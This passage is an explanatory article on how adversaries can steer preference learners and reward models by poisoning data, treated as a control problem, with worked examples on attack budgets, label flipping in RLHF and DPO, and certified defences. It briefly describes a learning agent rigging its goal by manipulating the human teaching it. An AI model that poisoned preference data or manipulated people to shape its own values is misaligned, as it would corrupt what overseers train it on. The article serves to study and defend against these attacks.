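# How an adversary can steer a system that learns users' preferences: reachability, speed and defence

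## What does it mean to treat a preference learner as a system that can be steered?

A preference learner is a system that keeps an estimate of what users want and updates it as new data arrive. A very simple example is a music service that offers a listener two songs at a time, one of type A and one of type B, and keeps a single number for how much that listener prefers A. Each time the listener picks a song, the service adjusts the number. Recommender systems, public leaderboards and language models that companies retrain on user feedback do much the same with far more numbers. Anyone who supplies some of the data can move the estimate, and an adversary may want to move it to a particular value. Control theory, which studies how inputs move a system over time, already has terms for describing which values the adversary can reach and how much effort that takes.

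### One score and its update rule

The service's number is its *state*. In general the state is everything a learner carries from one update to the next: its parameters, a user profile, a stored memory. The listener's choice is the *input*, a piece of data that changes the state. An *update rule* f turns the present state and the present input into the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x(t) is the state after t updates, u(t) is the input that arrives at that point, and the *time horizon* T is the number of updates considered. The past affects later updates only through the state, so the state must include everything from the past that those updates depend on. For example, if the service makes smaller adjustments as choices accumulate, the state must include the number of past choices as well as the score.

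The Bradley–Terry model supplies a natural f. In this model each option has a score, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores. Write θ for that difference and σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) for the logistic function. A θ of 0 means even odds, and a θ of 1 means a 73% chance of picking A. After each choice the service sets

θ ← θ + η(y − σ(θ))

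where y is 1 if the listener chose A and 0 if the listener chose B. The *step size* η fixes how far one piece of data moves the estimate. The bracket is the gap between what happened and what the model predicted, so a choice that the model expected barely moves the score and a surprising one moves it a lot, though never by more than η. With η = 0.5 and a start at 0, one pick of A moves θ to 0.25, a second moves it to 0.47 and a third to 0.66.

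Chess players know this rule as Elo. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, describe it as stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, where each result moves the ratings in the direction that would have made that result more probable. Elo raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's by the same amount, so the gap between them changes by twice that amount. With a single score, this factor of two is included in η. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) arrives at the form above, with the prediction subtracted from the outcome. Developers also commonly use the Bradley–Terry model to fit reward models, which score a language model's outputs during training. The toy service therefore uses the same arithmetic as much larger systems, although a theorem about one score does not automatically hold for a neural network.

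The *reachable set* contains every state that permitted inputs can produce from a given starting state within a given time. For the music service with η = 0.5, starting at 0 and allowing up to two choices, it has seven members: 0, ±0.25, ±0.47 and ±0.03. A system is *controllable* if permitted inputs can bring it from any state to any other in finite time. The music service is not controllable in this strict sense, because T choices can produce at most 2^T final scores, which cannot cover every real number. An attacker would rarely need an exact score, and we can calculate how close it can get. Reaching a state does not guarantee that the system stays there, because the listener's own choices start pulling the score back once the attacker stops.

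### Learning values instead of stating them

Researchers in AI safety use the term *value learning* for inferring what people want instead of being told it. LessWrong's *Value learning* traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey in 2011, who wanted an artificial agent to weigh many possible utility functions by their probability instead of being given a single fixed one. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, gives the usual reason for learning values rather than specifying them. A powerful machine with the goal of curing cancer could pursue it by stealing resources or kidnapping test subjects, because nothing in the goal rules these out, and designers who forbid such methods one at a time will miss some. Nobody can write rules by hand for recognising a cat in a video frame, but a system can learn to recognise one from labelled examples, and Soares considers whether values could be learned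 in the same way.

When a system learns values from data, those values depend on the data. Soares worries mainly about unintentional gaps in the examples. An adversary raises a different problem, because inferring preferences from behaviour requires an assumption about why people act as they do. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) says that methods such as inverse reinforcement learning, which infer goals from actions, assume that "the person acts to effectively achieve what they want". A fake listener who picks B twenty times is also acting effectively, but their goal is to influence a score in the service's database, and the service mistakes the picks for a taste in music.

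A good teacher solves the same kind of problem as an attacker, choosing data for their effect on a learner, but the teacher wants the learner to reach the truth. In an experiment in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person drives a robot around a grid while the robot infers which places the person values. In the paper's illustrated example, a demonstrator who heads straight for the best spot and stays there leaves the robot with a poor picture of those values, while one who visits both of the good areas leaves it with a much better one. The preferences are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the demonstrations.

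### The attacker's problem as optimal control

Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, wrote the attacker's problem down in general form. Control engineers call the system under control the *plant*. Zhu's plant is the learner, and the control signal is the data. The attacker picks inputs u(0), …, u(T−1) from a permitted set so as to minimise

terminal cost of x(T) + the sum, over all steps t, of the running cost of (x(t), u(t))

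while the state follows x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) from its given start. The running cost stands for effort or risk of detection, such as the number of items the attacker alters or how far each one departs from a clean version. The terminal cost stands for distance from the target belief. Zhu lets it take several shapes: infinite for any miss, growing with the distance, or infinite only outside a target region. The region is often the realistic case. Someone who wants the music service to recommend A needs θ to be positive and has no use for an exact value.

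An attacker may be able to reach a target but do better by stopping short of it. Suppose the attacker wants θ = 1 and tries to minimize a total penalty of 0.2 per fake choice plus the final distance |θ − 1|. The score θ starts at 0 with η = 0.5, no honest choices arrive, and the attacker can stop at any time. Five fake picks of A raise the score to 0.98, so the target is reachable for practical purposes. But the first pick reduces the distance by 0.25, the second by 0.22 and the third by only 0.19, which is less than the 0.2 penalty it adds. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore stops after two picks, at θ = 0.47.

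Reachability describes what an attacker could bring about, and optimal control describes how to do it with the least effort. Neither measures how likely an attack is, so calculating that five fake picks would be enough is not evidence that anyone has made them. The likelihood depends on who has a motive, which the equations leave out, as well as how easily they can open accounts and whether anyone at the service is looking.

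Zhu also acknowledges that real update rules are usually highly nonlinear and that an attacker may not know them fully, so writing the problem down does not solve it. Adding up costs step by step represents the attacker's effort better than a moderator's suspicion, because a moderator may ignore four identical votes and investigate at the fifth. Including the moderator's tally in the state fixes this but makes the problem larger. Most work of this kind also leaves out a defender who responds, though Zhu suggests limiting the attacker's controllability as a generic defence.

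### One large decision or many small ones

A *batch* learner collects all its data first and then fits a model once. *Data poisoning* means choosing or altering training data so that the learner ends with a belief the attacker wants. For a batch learner, this is a control problem with a single step (horizon T = 1), where the input is the whole training set and f is the entire training procedure. Zhu calls this case degenerate and notes that control theory may have few ready algorithms for it. The difficulty lies in f, because training is itself an optimisation. The attacker has to optimise over data sets, and for each candidate the learner optimises over parameters.

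An *online* learner updates after every item, so each item is a separate input and the attacker faces a many-step problem in which timing matters. Suppose the music service again sees two picks of A and one of B. The score ends at 0.16 if B comes last and at 0.28 if B comes first, so an attacker who controls the single B should place it last. A batch fit to the same three choices gives the same answer in either order.

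Some systems combine streaming and batch updates. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a site where people judge pairs of AI agents that carry out the same computer task. A streaming Bradley–Terry update changes two agents' scores as soon as a vote resolves their comparison, and a second procedure periodically refits all scores from every admissible vote. In an example with illustrative figures, the streaming update takes about 10 milliseconds and the refit runs every 30 seconds. The public leaderboard shows the refitted scores because only the refit can drop a vote that later turns out to be bad. Repeated refitting gives an attacker a multi-step problem in which the stored votes are part of the state, because votes accumulate between runs and the attacker can check the leaderboard before sending more.

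### What the attacker can see, change and supply

The reachable set and the plan that takes the least effort both depend on what the attacker can do. A taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Vassilev's slides on the subject list control over the training set, control over the model, control over the source code and query access as separate capabilities. For a preference learner, four capabilities matter most.

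| Power | Weaker attacker | Stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| What it sees | Only outputs, such as recommendations | The update rule, the current state and all data so far |
| What it can change | Existing items, by small amounts | Any item, including invented ones |
| Its share of the data, ε | Few items, arriving at random moments | Many items, placed where it likes |
| Whether it adapts | No: it fixes all the data beforehand | Yes: it watches the learner and chooses each input accordingly |

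On the first row, the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) distinguishes full, partial and no knowledge of the model's internals. An attacker with no knowledge can still build a substitute model and craft data against it. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) takes a middle position for the online case. Its attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and every item so far, but not future items or the distribution that produces them. The attacker can alter each item as it arrives, with a penalty that depends on the size of the change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) covers both entries in the second row: attackers who perturb data within set bounds and attackers who replace items outright.

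The attacker's share of the data can mean a budget of examples that the attacker chooses, or the probability that the attacker gets a chance to tamper with each example. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) calls only the first "poisoning" and the second "noise". *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies poisoning of the second kind, in which each incoming item is the attacker's with probability ε, as when a small fraction of a large user population is hostile. With 1,000 choices and ε = 0.05, either attacker controls about 50, but the one with a budget can save them all for the end. Under a fixed step size the latest inputs have the most influence, so a safety result for the chance-driven attacker may not hold for the attacker with a budget.

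The last row separates the *static* attacker from the *adaptive* one. If the attacker knows f and the starting state exactly and nobody else sends data, it gains nothing by watching the learner, because it can compute every future state in advance. Adapting can help when something is uncertain, such as what honest users will do next. Bose and colleagues give their attacker the learner's full history anyway, because they want upper limits on harm that hold in the worst case. They also note that a determined outsider can sometimes infer hidden parameters from a model's predictions alone.

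### Belief, behaviour and the person

So far the state has been a model's belief about one user. That belief can also be stored as text. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) describes an assistant that turns the comment on a thumbs-down into a standing rule in its prompt. The prompt can hold up to 15 rules, and adding one requires no retraining. During testing, a reviewer's request for target descriptions in numbered lists served as a correction rule. One comment can therefore make any change to the state that a sentence can express, and somebody who took over an analyst's account would supply all of that analyst's feedback.

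An attacker may instead try to change how the model behaves toward everyone. Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains deployed models on what its users do. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that its autocomplete model handles over 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept or reject, with each training step taking 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that the company can ship a new version of its coding agent, Composer, as often as every five hours. One person's clicks are a tiny share of this data, but any change they cause affects all users. Behaviour can also drift without an attacker. At one point training pushed Composer toward asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise code it had not written,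 and the team had to change the reward.

Separating what a system believes about one user from how it behaves toward all users is a design problem. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) uses logged conversations to study how to make lasting changes to a model that apply only under the conditions the feedback supports. If a change is not limited in this way, a remark about one task can alter the model's behaviour on others.

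The user's actual preferences are a different target because they are outside the learner. Including them in the same framework requires a second state, p, for what the person wants, and a second update rule for how messages and recommendations change p. If an attacker feeds the music service false choices, θ becomes wrong about the listener. But an attacker could instead persuade the listener to like B. The listener would then honestly pick B and θ would follow correctly, so a filter that looks for fake data would find none.

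The learning system may also do the steering itself. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, point out that an agent that learns its goal from people while already acting on it could manipulate the learning by manipulating the human. They call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's own actions can shift, on average, which goal it ends up learning. Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent names, where banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the career by choosing whom to ask. Neither parent changes their mind, so this is steering by selective questioning. The definition of riggability also covers persuasion, since in both cases the learned goal depends on what the agent did. The two differ a great deal for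 the person being questioned or persuaded, but p is the only variable that reflects the difference.

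## Which beliefs about preferences can an attacker bring the learner to?

If only fake picks came in, an attacker could eventually drive the music service's score as high or as low as they liked. If honest picks keep arriving too, the beliefs the attacker can maintain depend on how the fake picks compare with the honest ones.

### The long-run range for one pair

Let honest users pick A with probability p, and let a share ε of the incoming choices come from an attacker who picks A with probability a. The chance that the next choice is A is then

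q = (1 − ε)p + εa

and the score changes by η(q − σ(θ)) per update on average. This is positive while the learned probability σ(θ) is below q and negative while it is above, so the score drifts towards the point where σ(θ) = q. With a small step size it then stays close to that point. The attacker can set a anywhere from 0 (always B) to 1 (always A), so it can hold the learned probability anywhere from

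(1 − ε)p to (1 − ε)p + ε

If honest users pick A with probability p = 0.88, an attacker who makes 5% of the choices can hold the learned probability anywhere between 0.836 and 0.886. The attacker can lower it much more than raise it, because most fake picks of A only duplicate what an honest user would have done. To make the service believe that people prefer B, the attacker must bring (1 − ε) × 0.88 below 0.5, which requires ε above about 0.43. If honest users were almost indifferent, with p = 0.51, an ε of about 2% would be enough. Close contests also occur in practice. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a few votes can change the top of a Bradley–Terry ranking of language models.

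The order of the picks makes no difference to the long-run average. Adding up the update rule over T choices gives

average of σ(θ) = fraction of picks that were A − (θ(T) − θ(0))/(ηT)

The last term shrinks to zero as T grows, because even an unbroken run of picks for one song raises its score more and more slowly. So no schedule of fake picks can move the long-run average outside the range, although a well-timed burst of them can take the score outside it for a while.

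An attacker can reverse a preference with fewer votes by changing honest votes than by adding fake ones. Suppose a service refits its score to 100 honest votes, 88 of them for A. The attacker would have to add 77 fake votes for B to reverse the preference, and these would make up 43.5% of the data. Changing existing votes from A to B would take only 39, because each change removes a vote for A as well as adding one for B.

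### The share on the contested pair

The ε in these formulas is the attacker's share of the choices between A and B. Suppose 20 honest users have compared the two songs and the attacker adds 80 comparisons, all for B. The learned probability falls to 0.2 × 0.88, or about 0.18. If the service also holds a million comparisons of other songs, the attacker's share of the whole data set is less than 0.01%, but the learned probability is still about 0.18. So a low overall share of fake votes is weak evidence that any particular comparison is sound, and items that few people have rated are the most vulnerable.

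Other comparisons can help if they connect the two songs. In a full Bradley–Terry ranking, each song has its own score, so honest comparisons of A with C and of B with C also help estimate the gap between A and B. Comparisons among songs with no such link to A and B don't affect the estimate.

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang et al., 2024) tested attackers who could flip preference labels but could not alter the items people had compared. One family of attacks flips the labels of comparisons that most resemble the outcome the attacker wants to promote or demote. In the most extreme case, the best attack succeeded almost every time with 0.3% of the labels flipped. Many other cases required between 1% and 10%, and the best method varied by domain. The 0.3% attack probably succeeded largely because a tiny fraction of all labels can be a large fraction of those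 relevant to the target.

### Many items that share features

Most recommenders and reward models do not keep a separate number for each pair. A simple alternative describes each item by a list of features and learns one weight per feature. An item's score is the sum of its features multiplied by their weights. Write w for the list of weights and d for the features of A minus the features of B. The Bradley–Terry update becomes

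w ← w + η(y − σ(w·d))d

The bracket is a single number, so each update moves w forwards or backwards along d. After any number of updates, w equals its starting value plus a weighted sum of the differences from the comparisons made so far. If w starts at zero, every reachable belief lies in the *span* of the available differences, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

For example, suppose a service describes songs by tempo and loudness, and in its catalogue any song that is faster than another is also louder by the same amount. The difference between any two songs is then a multiple of (1, 1), so weights that start at (0, 0) can only take the form (c, c). An attacker who wants the service to learn that a listener likes fast, quiet music needs weights like (1, −1), which no number of fake picks will produce. A listener who really does like fast, quiet music cannot teach the service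 that either. If someone adds one fast, quiet song to the catalogue, comparing it with a slow, quiet song gives the difference (1, 0), which together with (1, 1) spans the plane. An attacker who can upload songs may therefore be able to instil beliefs that are out of reach for one who can only submit picks.

Many training procedures also apply *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the weights start away from zero, decay can move them in directions that no comparison affects, but only towards zero, and the attacker can't control how it moves them there.

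Some targets are unreachable even when the attacker can set every weight. Suppose tempo is the only feature and three songs have tempos 0, ½ and 1. The middle song's score is always the average of the other two, so no weight makes it the sole favourite. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) finds a similar condition for linear bandits, which are learners that repeatedly choose an option and update on the reward. The attacker alters the rewards to try to make the learner choose one target option most of the time, and the total size of the alterations must grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Whether this is possible depends on whether some set of weights leaves the target's reward unchanged and gives every other option a lower reward than the target, and no such weights exist for the middle song.

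Control theory has a general test for systems whose update is linear. Suppose the state x has n numbers and changes according to

x(t+1) = Mx(t) + Nu(t)

where M and N are fixed matrices and the input u can take any value. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[N, MN, M²N, …, M^(n−1)N]

has rank n, meaning that its columns span all n dimensions. The columns of N are the directions in which an input pushes the state directly. The columns of MN show where the system's own dynamics carry that push one step later, and so on.

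These indirect routes can expand the set of beliefs an attacker can reach. For example, a service might keep one score for an artist and another for a genre. Fake picks change only the artist's score, but at each step the genre's score moves a tenth of the way towards the artist's. Here N is (1, 0) and MN is (1, 0.1). The two columns point in different directions, so the rank is 2 and an attacker can set both scores while directly changing only one. The feature learner has no such routes. Without weight decay, its weights don't change when no data arrive, so M is the identity matrix, every block equals N, and the test reduces to whether the available differences span the whole space. The Bradley–Terry update is nonlinear because σ is, but the span limit still holds.

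Even with full rank, a real attacker may not be able to reach every belief, because the theorem allows inputs of any size, while a single vote has a limited effect and honest votes counteract the attacker's. A lower rank is more informative, since it means there is at least one direction in which no input, however large, can move the learner's beliefs.

### Hypotheses with zero prior probability

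A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for each hypothesis about what people want. When data arrive, it multiplies each probability by how well that hypothesis predicted the data, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A hypothesis that starts with probability zero therefore stays at zero, whatever data arrive.

Suppose a service considers three hypotheses, that a listener picks A over B 20%, 50% or 80% of the time, and gives them prior probabilities of 0, ½ and ½. An attacker who sends only picks of B moves almost all the probability to the 50% hypothesis. The predicted chance of A falls towards 50% but never below it, however long the attack lasts.

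The protection disappears if the prior is small but not zero. Each pick of B multiplies the odds of the 20% hypothesis against the 50% one by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. If the 20% hypothesis starts with a prior of one in a million and the other two split the rest equally, it becomes the most probable of the three after 28 picks of B. A designer can therefore make a belief unreachable only by giving it a prior of zero, and then no honest evidence can establish it either. This would be a serious drawback for the kind of agent Dewey proposed, because the designers might exclude the correct utility function.

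### Bounding the reachable set from both sides

For the one-pair learner, we know the exact range. An attacker who always picks B holds the learned probability at (1 − ε)p, and the formula proves that no attacker with the same share can hold it lower. For most larger learners, nobody can calculate the reachable set exactly, so researchers bound it from both sides. A successful attack gives an *inner bound*, because it shows that a state is reachable. A proof that no permitted data can produce certain states gives an *outer bound*. The states between the two bounds remain undecided, and a failed attack doesn't prove that they are unreachable, because somebody may find a better attack.

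*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives upper and lower bounds on the number of fake examples an attacker needs for one family of learners. The attacker picks a target model and adds examples to a clean training set one at a time. At each step, the attacker trains a model on all the data so far, finds the example on which that model does worst compared with the target, and adds it. The paper proves that the trained model approaches any *attainable* target (one that some training data could produce), as long as the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is a global one) and the training is suitably regularised. With T added examples, the remaining gap in loss shrinks roughly in proportion to log(T)/T.

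The paper also proves a minimum number of examples that the attacker must add. With fewer, some other model fits the combined data better than the target does, so training will not choose the target. In one experiment on census data, a linear classifier predicted whether people had high or low incomes, and the attacker wanted it to label a chosen group of low earners as high earners. The attack added 1,866 examples to 15,682 clean ones, and accuracy on the group fell from 100% to 0.5%. The calculated minimum for reaching the resulting model was about 1,667, so the attack was close to the best possible. The gap was wider for a classifier of handwritten digits, where one attack used 1,737 examples and the calculated minimum was 874. Suya and colleagues could not compute a valid minimum for logistic regression, the model closest to Bradley–Terry, because that requires solving a maximisation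 that they could only approximate.

### A minimum share for each target

*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) shows when no set of fake examples can bring the learner to a target model. A target counts as reachable if, at that model, the average push from the fake data cancels the average push from the honest data. This condition generalises the steady state of the music service.

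In logistic regression, a fake example can push the weights outwards, away from zero along the target's own direction, with a strength of at most about 0.28 (measured as the push multiplied by the weights). The limit exists because an example that the target model already predicts confidently exerts almost no push. If the honest data pull inwards at the target with strength s, the attacker needs at least s/0.28 fake examples for every honest one to produce the target. If the honest data do not pull inwards, there is no minimum. Least-squares regression has no minimum for any target, because a single example can push as hard as the attacker likes in any direction.

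In the music service, the share of fake examples an attacker needs depends heavily on which inputs are permitted. Suppose the attacker wants a score of −0.01, just past the point where the service starts to favour B. Honest users pull inwards with a strength of 0.01 × (0.88 − 0.4975), or about 0.0038. Dividing by 0.28 gives roughly 0.014 fake examples per honest one, a share of about 1.4%. This is far below the 43% calculated earlier because Lu and colleagues let the attacker invent examples with any features. To manage with 1.4%, the attacker would have to submit comparisons between imaginary songs whose features differ about 128 times as much as those of A and B. If the service accepts only ordinary votes on A and B, the 43% figure still applies.

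In a small two-dimensional test, the attack that Lu and colleagues built cut a classifier's accuracy from 100% to zero once the ratio of fake to honest data reached the calculated threshold. But an attacker can do great harm without reaching its exact target. For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the target model was about 71 percentage points less accurate than the clean one, and the calculated threshold for reaching it was 1.15 fake examples per honest one. The attack cut accuracy by 64 points with only 0.1 fake examples per honest one. The threshold of 1.15 comes from a formula for two classes, and the proved minimum for ten digits is about a quarter of that, which is still above 0.1. A proof that an attacker can't reach one set of parameters is therefore little assurance of safety if the attacker can do similar harm with others.

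Comparable bounds exist for preference data. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds on how many comparisons an attacker must supply to make a learner adopt a chosen policy. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) reports that the number of added comparisons must grow in proportion to the size of the original data set. This fits the music service, where the share of fake votes on a pair matters rather than their absolute number.

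Yang and colleagues studied attackers who flip existing labels. In the music service, changing a vote from A to B changes the bracket in the update rule by exactly 1, whatever the current score. They proved an equivalent result for a simplified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each flip shifts the training gradient by a fixed multiple of the feature difference between the two responses. With n comparisons there are at most 2^n combined shifts, and the attacker can reach a target exactly only if one of them cancels the gradient from the clean data there. Deciding whether flips can get within a given distance of a target is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. But because each flip has a limited effect, it is easy to calculate a minimum number of flips, which is the size of the clean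 gradient at the target divided by twice DPO's temperature setting. Some flips have much more effect than others, and a defence in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) that discards the highest-impact pairs helps most when the flips fall on those pairs.

### Enclosing everything that training can produce

A defender can try to enclose all the reachable states at once instead of testing one target at a time. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this with a calculation that runs alongside ordinary training. The calculation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each step, it works out the smallest and largest change that any permitted poisoning could cause, given any parameters within the current limits, and updates the limits to match. The final limits form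 a box that contains every model the attacker could have produced. If all the models in the box make the same prediction for some input, no permitted attack can change that prediction.

The box usually also contains models that no attack could produce. In the music service with η = 0.5 and a starting score of 0, suppose the attacker controls the first choice and an honest listener then picks A. The first choice takes the score to −0.25 or 0.25, and the second takes it to 0.03 or 0.47. The box method gives a range from −0.03 to 0.53 because it adds the largest possible push to the largest possible score, although the largest push happens at the smallest score. The honest pick brought the two possible outcomes closer together, but the box grew wider and now includes a preference for B that the attacker could not have caused.

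This slack accumulates over many steps and parameters. Sosnin and colleagues report that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual, and that the bounds loosen as models grow. They obtained meaningful results when they retrained only the last part of a network that classifies retinal scans, using batches of 6,000 images. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until the attacker could corrupt about 600 labels per batch.

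Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, treat training as a non-linear dynamical system and connect their method to reachability analysis, the branch of control theory that computes such enclosures. They extend the method from boxes to shapes that can represent dependencies between parameters, which gives tighter limits but takes much more computation. The guarantees assume that the starting parameters and the order of the data are fixed. Assuming a fixed order is strong for a preference learner that updates on votes as they arrive, because an attacker may be able to choose when to vote.

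With enough computation, the inner and outer bounds can meet. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* puts the attacker's choices, the whole training run and the final test into one optimisation problem. Each valid solution the solver finds is a working attack, and each limit it proves on the best solution certifies that no attack can do better than that limit. The answer is exact once the best attack found reaches the limit. On a data set of 100 points with a linear model, the solver closed the gap within an hour only for attackers who could flip at most five labels. For larger attacks, its limit was still valid but not exact.

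### What carries over to neural networks

The span limit holds exactly for a neural network if developers freeze its internal features and retrain only a final linear layer. If they train the whole network, the features change too, and the same comparison can push the parameters in a different direction after each update. The directions available at the start then no longer limit which parameters training can reach. Yang and colleagues note that the effect of a label flip in a general model likewise depends on the model's current parameters.

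The proof by Suya and colleagues that their attack converges does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex. The condition from Lu and colleagues only partly holds for these networks. Too little fake data still rules a target out, but enough of it no longer guarantees that the target is reachable. Experiments by Lu and colleagues also show why the failure of known attacks is poor evidence of safety. With 3 fake images for every 100 honest ones, an earlier attack reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, by 5.5 percentage points, while their own attack reduced it by 13.7 points.

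An attacker cannot make a Bradley–Terry reward model, however large, prefer response A to B, B to C and C to A for the same prompt. The model gives each response a single score, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must also score higher than C. For the same reason, the model cannot learn such a cycle even if the users' honest majority votes form one.

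## How quickly can the belief be moved?

An attacker who can move the learner to a target belief may need so many inputs that somebody notices before the attack succeeds. How many it takes depends on the learner's step size, how confident the learner already is, and how well the attacker chooses the inputs. The time the attack takes also depends on how often the learner updates.

### Constant and shrinking step sizes

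A simple learner might estimate only an average rating m, replacing it with m + η(u − m) after each new rating u. If the attacker supplies every new rating and always sends the same value, each update closes a fraction η of the remaining gap between m and that value, so (1 − η)^k of the original gap is left after k updates.

A running average instead gives every rating equal weight. The update rule has the same form, but the step size after n ratings is 1/(n + 1), so it shrinks as ratings accumulate. Zhu uses this rule to update a bandit learner. If the learner already has 1,000 ratings, k fake ones leave 1,000/(1,000 + k) of the gap.

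| Share of the gap closed | Constant step, η = 0.01 | Running average over 1,000 earlier ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69 updates | 1,000 updates |
| 90% | 230 updates | 9,000 updates |
| 99% | 459 updates | 99,000 updates |

The running average is hard to move only when it already includes many ratings. With ten earlier ratings, ten fake ones would move it halfway to the fake value, so beliefs about new users and new items are easy to move under either rule.

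If the attacker supplies only a share ε of the ratings, the constant-step learner moves toward a mixture of the honest and fake values, and still takes 69 updates, on average, to cover half the distance. The step size determines this speed, while ε determines how far the estimate will eventually move. With ε = 0.05, only three or four of those 69 ratings are fake.

A learner that follows real changes of taste quickly can also be moved quickly by an attacker, because the update rule receives the same numbers in both cases. If a listener's taste changes after 1,000 ratings, it takes another 1,000 to move the running average halfway to the new taste. With a constant step of 0.1, the listener or an attacker can move the estimate halfway in 7 updates. A larger step also makes the estimate noisier. When tastes are stable, the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 199 ratings with a step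 of 0.01, and of 19 ratings with a step of 0.1.

Designers can make the step shrink even faster, but then the learner eventually stops learning. If the step after the first 1,000 ratings were 1/n² instead of 1/n, an endless stream of identical new ratings would close only 0.1% of the gap. Both an attacker and the user could hardly change what such a learner believes.

### Undoing a belief and building its opposite

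In the Bradley–Terry model, the speed also depends on the current score. Suppose the music service has η = 0.1 and a score of θ = 2, so it predicts that the listener will pick A 88% of the time. If the attacker sends only picks of B, each one lowers the score by ησ(θ), which is 0.088 at first, 0.05 when the score reaches 0, and 0.012 when it reaches −2.

Treating the score as falling continuously gives a formula for the number of comparisons. Crossing a small stretch dθ takes dθ/(ησ(θ)) comparisons, and adding these up from a starting score a down to a lower score b gives

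[(a − b) + e^(−b) − e^(−a)] / η

An adversary needs about 29 comparisons to move the belief from 2 to 0 and about 84 more to move it from 0 to −2, although the distance is the same. Applying the update rule one comparison at a time gives nearly the same counts.

The first stretch is faster because a pick moves the score more when the learner gave it a low probability, and each pick of B raises the probability the learner gives to the next one. By symmetry, an honest listener starting from 0 would need about 84 straight picks of A to build the score of 2 that the attacker removes with 29 picks of B. Extreme beliefs take even longer to build, and going from −2 to −4 would take another 492 comparisons. An attacker who only wants the service to stop recommending A therefore needs far fewer comparisons than one who wants it to be sure of B.

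### The fastest path with many features

With a single score, the fastest way down is to pick B every time. If a learner has many weights and the attacker can also choose the items, planning matters, because the item that helps most now may leave the weights somewhere hard to move from. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, looked for the shortest sequence of items that takes a learner from one set of weights to another. Their learner predicts a number, such as a rating, as w·x, where x lists the item's features. After each item it updates

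w ← w + η(y − w·x)x

where y is the rating that the teacher supplies. The teacher knows the update rule and the starting weights, and nobody else sends data. In the experiments, x has length at most 1 and y lies between −1 and 1. Without limits of this kind, one item with an extreme rating could take the weights to the target in a single step.

Lessard and colleagues treat the updates as continuous motion and apply Pontryagin's maximum principle, a result from optimal control. The principle adds a list of numbers, the *co-state*, which measures how the shortest remaining time would change if each weight were slightly different. At every moment on a fastest path, the teacher supplies the item that reduces the remaining time at the highest possible rate. A separate equation determines how the co-state changes, so a guess at its starting value fixes the path, and a computer can adjust the guess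 until the path ends at the target. A path can satisfy these conditions without being the fastest. In one example, two guesses both led to the target, but the paths took different amounts of time.

The analysis simplifies the search by showing that the teacher can always use the highest permitted rating and that some fastest path always lies in a two-dimensional plane, even if the learner has thousands of weights. Lessard and colleagues divide the solutions into five regimes by how the weights and the co-state line up. When the two lie along one line, the weights can move straight to the origin, through it and out the other side. In general positions the path bends and can look like a detour.

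A teacher can often reach the target with fewer items by taking an indirect route. A greedy teacher chooses whichever item brings the weights closest to the target at that step. In three tests with η = 0.01, it needed 219, 241 and 310 items, while the best sequences found by optimal control needed 151, 153 and 259.

Greedy choice loses time because large weights are much easier to shrink than to enlarge. At η = 0.01, a single item can shorten weights of length 8 by 0.09 but lengthen them by only about 0.0003. A greedy teacher makes fast progress at first, but can arrive at weights that point in the right direction and are too small, which it then has to lengthen in tiny steps. In the most extreme comparison, between weights of (16, 0) and (0, 8), greedy choice took 10,581 items, moving in a straight line took 2,849 and optimal control took 346. The paper lists (0, 8) as the starting point,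 but the counts fit only a start at (16, 0), because going from length 8 to 16 would take about 38,000 items under the stated limits.

A smaller step size lengthens the attack without changing its route much. One of the test problems took 75 items at η = 0.02 and 1,499 at η = 0.001. A sequence worked out in advance is also fragile because, as Lessard and colleagues note, even small numerical errors build up and carry the learner off the planned path. Honest data arriving between the adversary's items would push the learner off that path much sooner.

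### Good teachers and attackers

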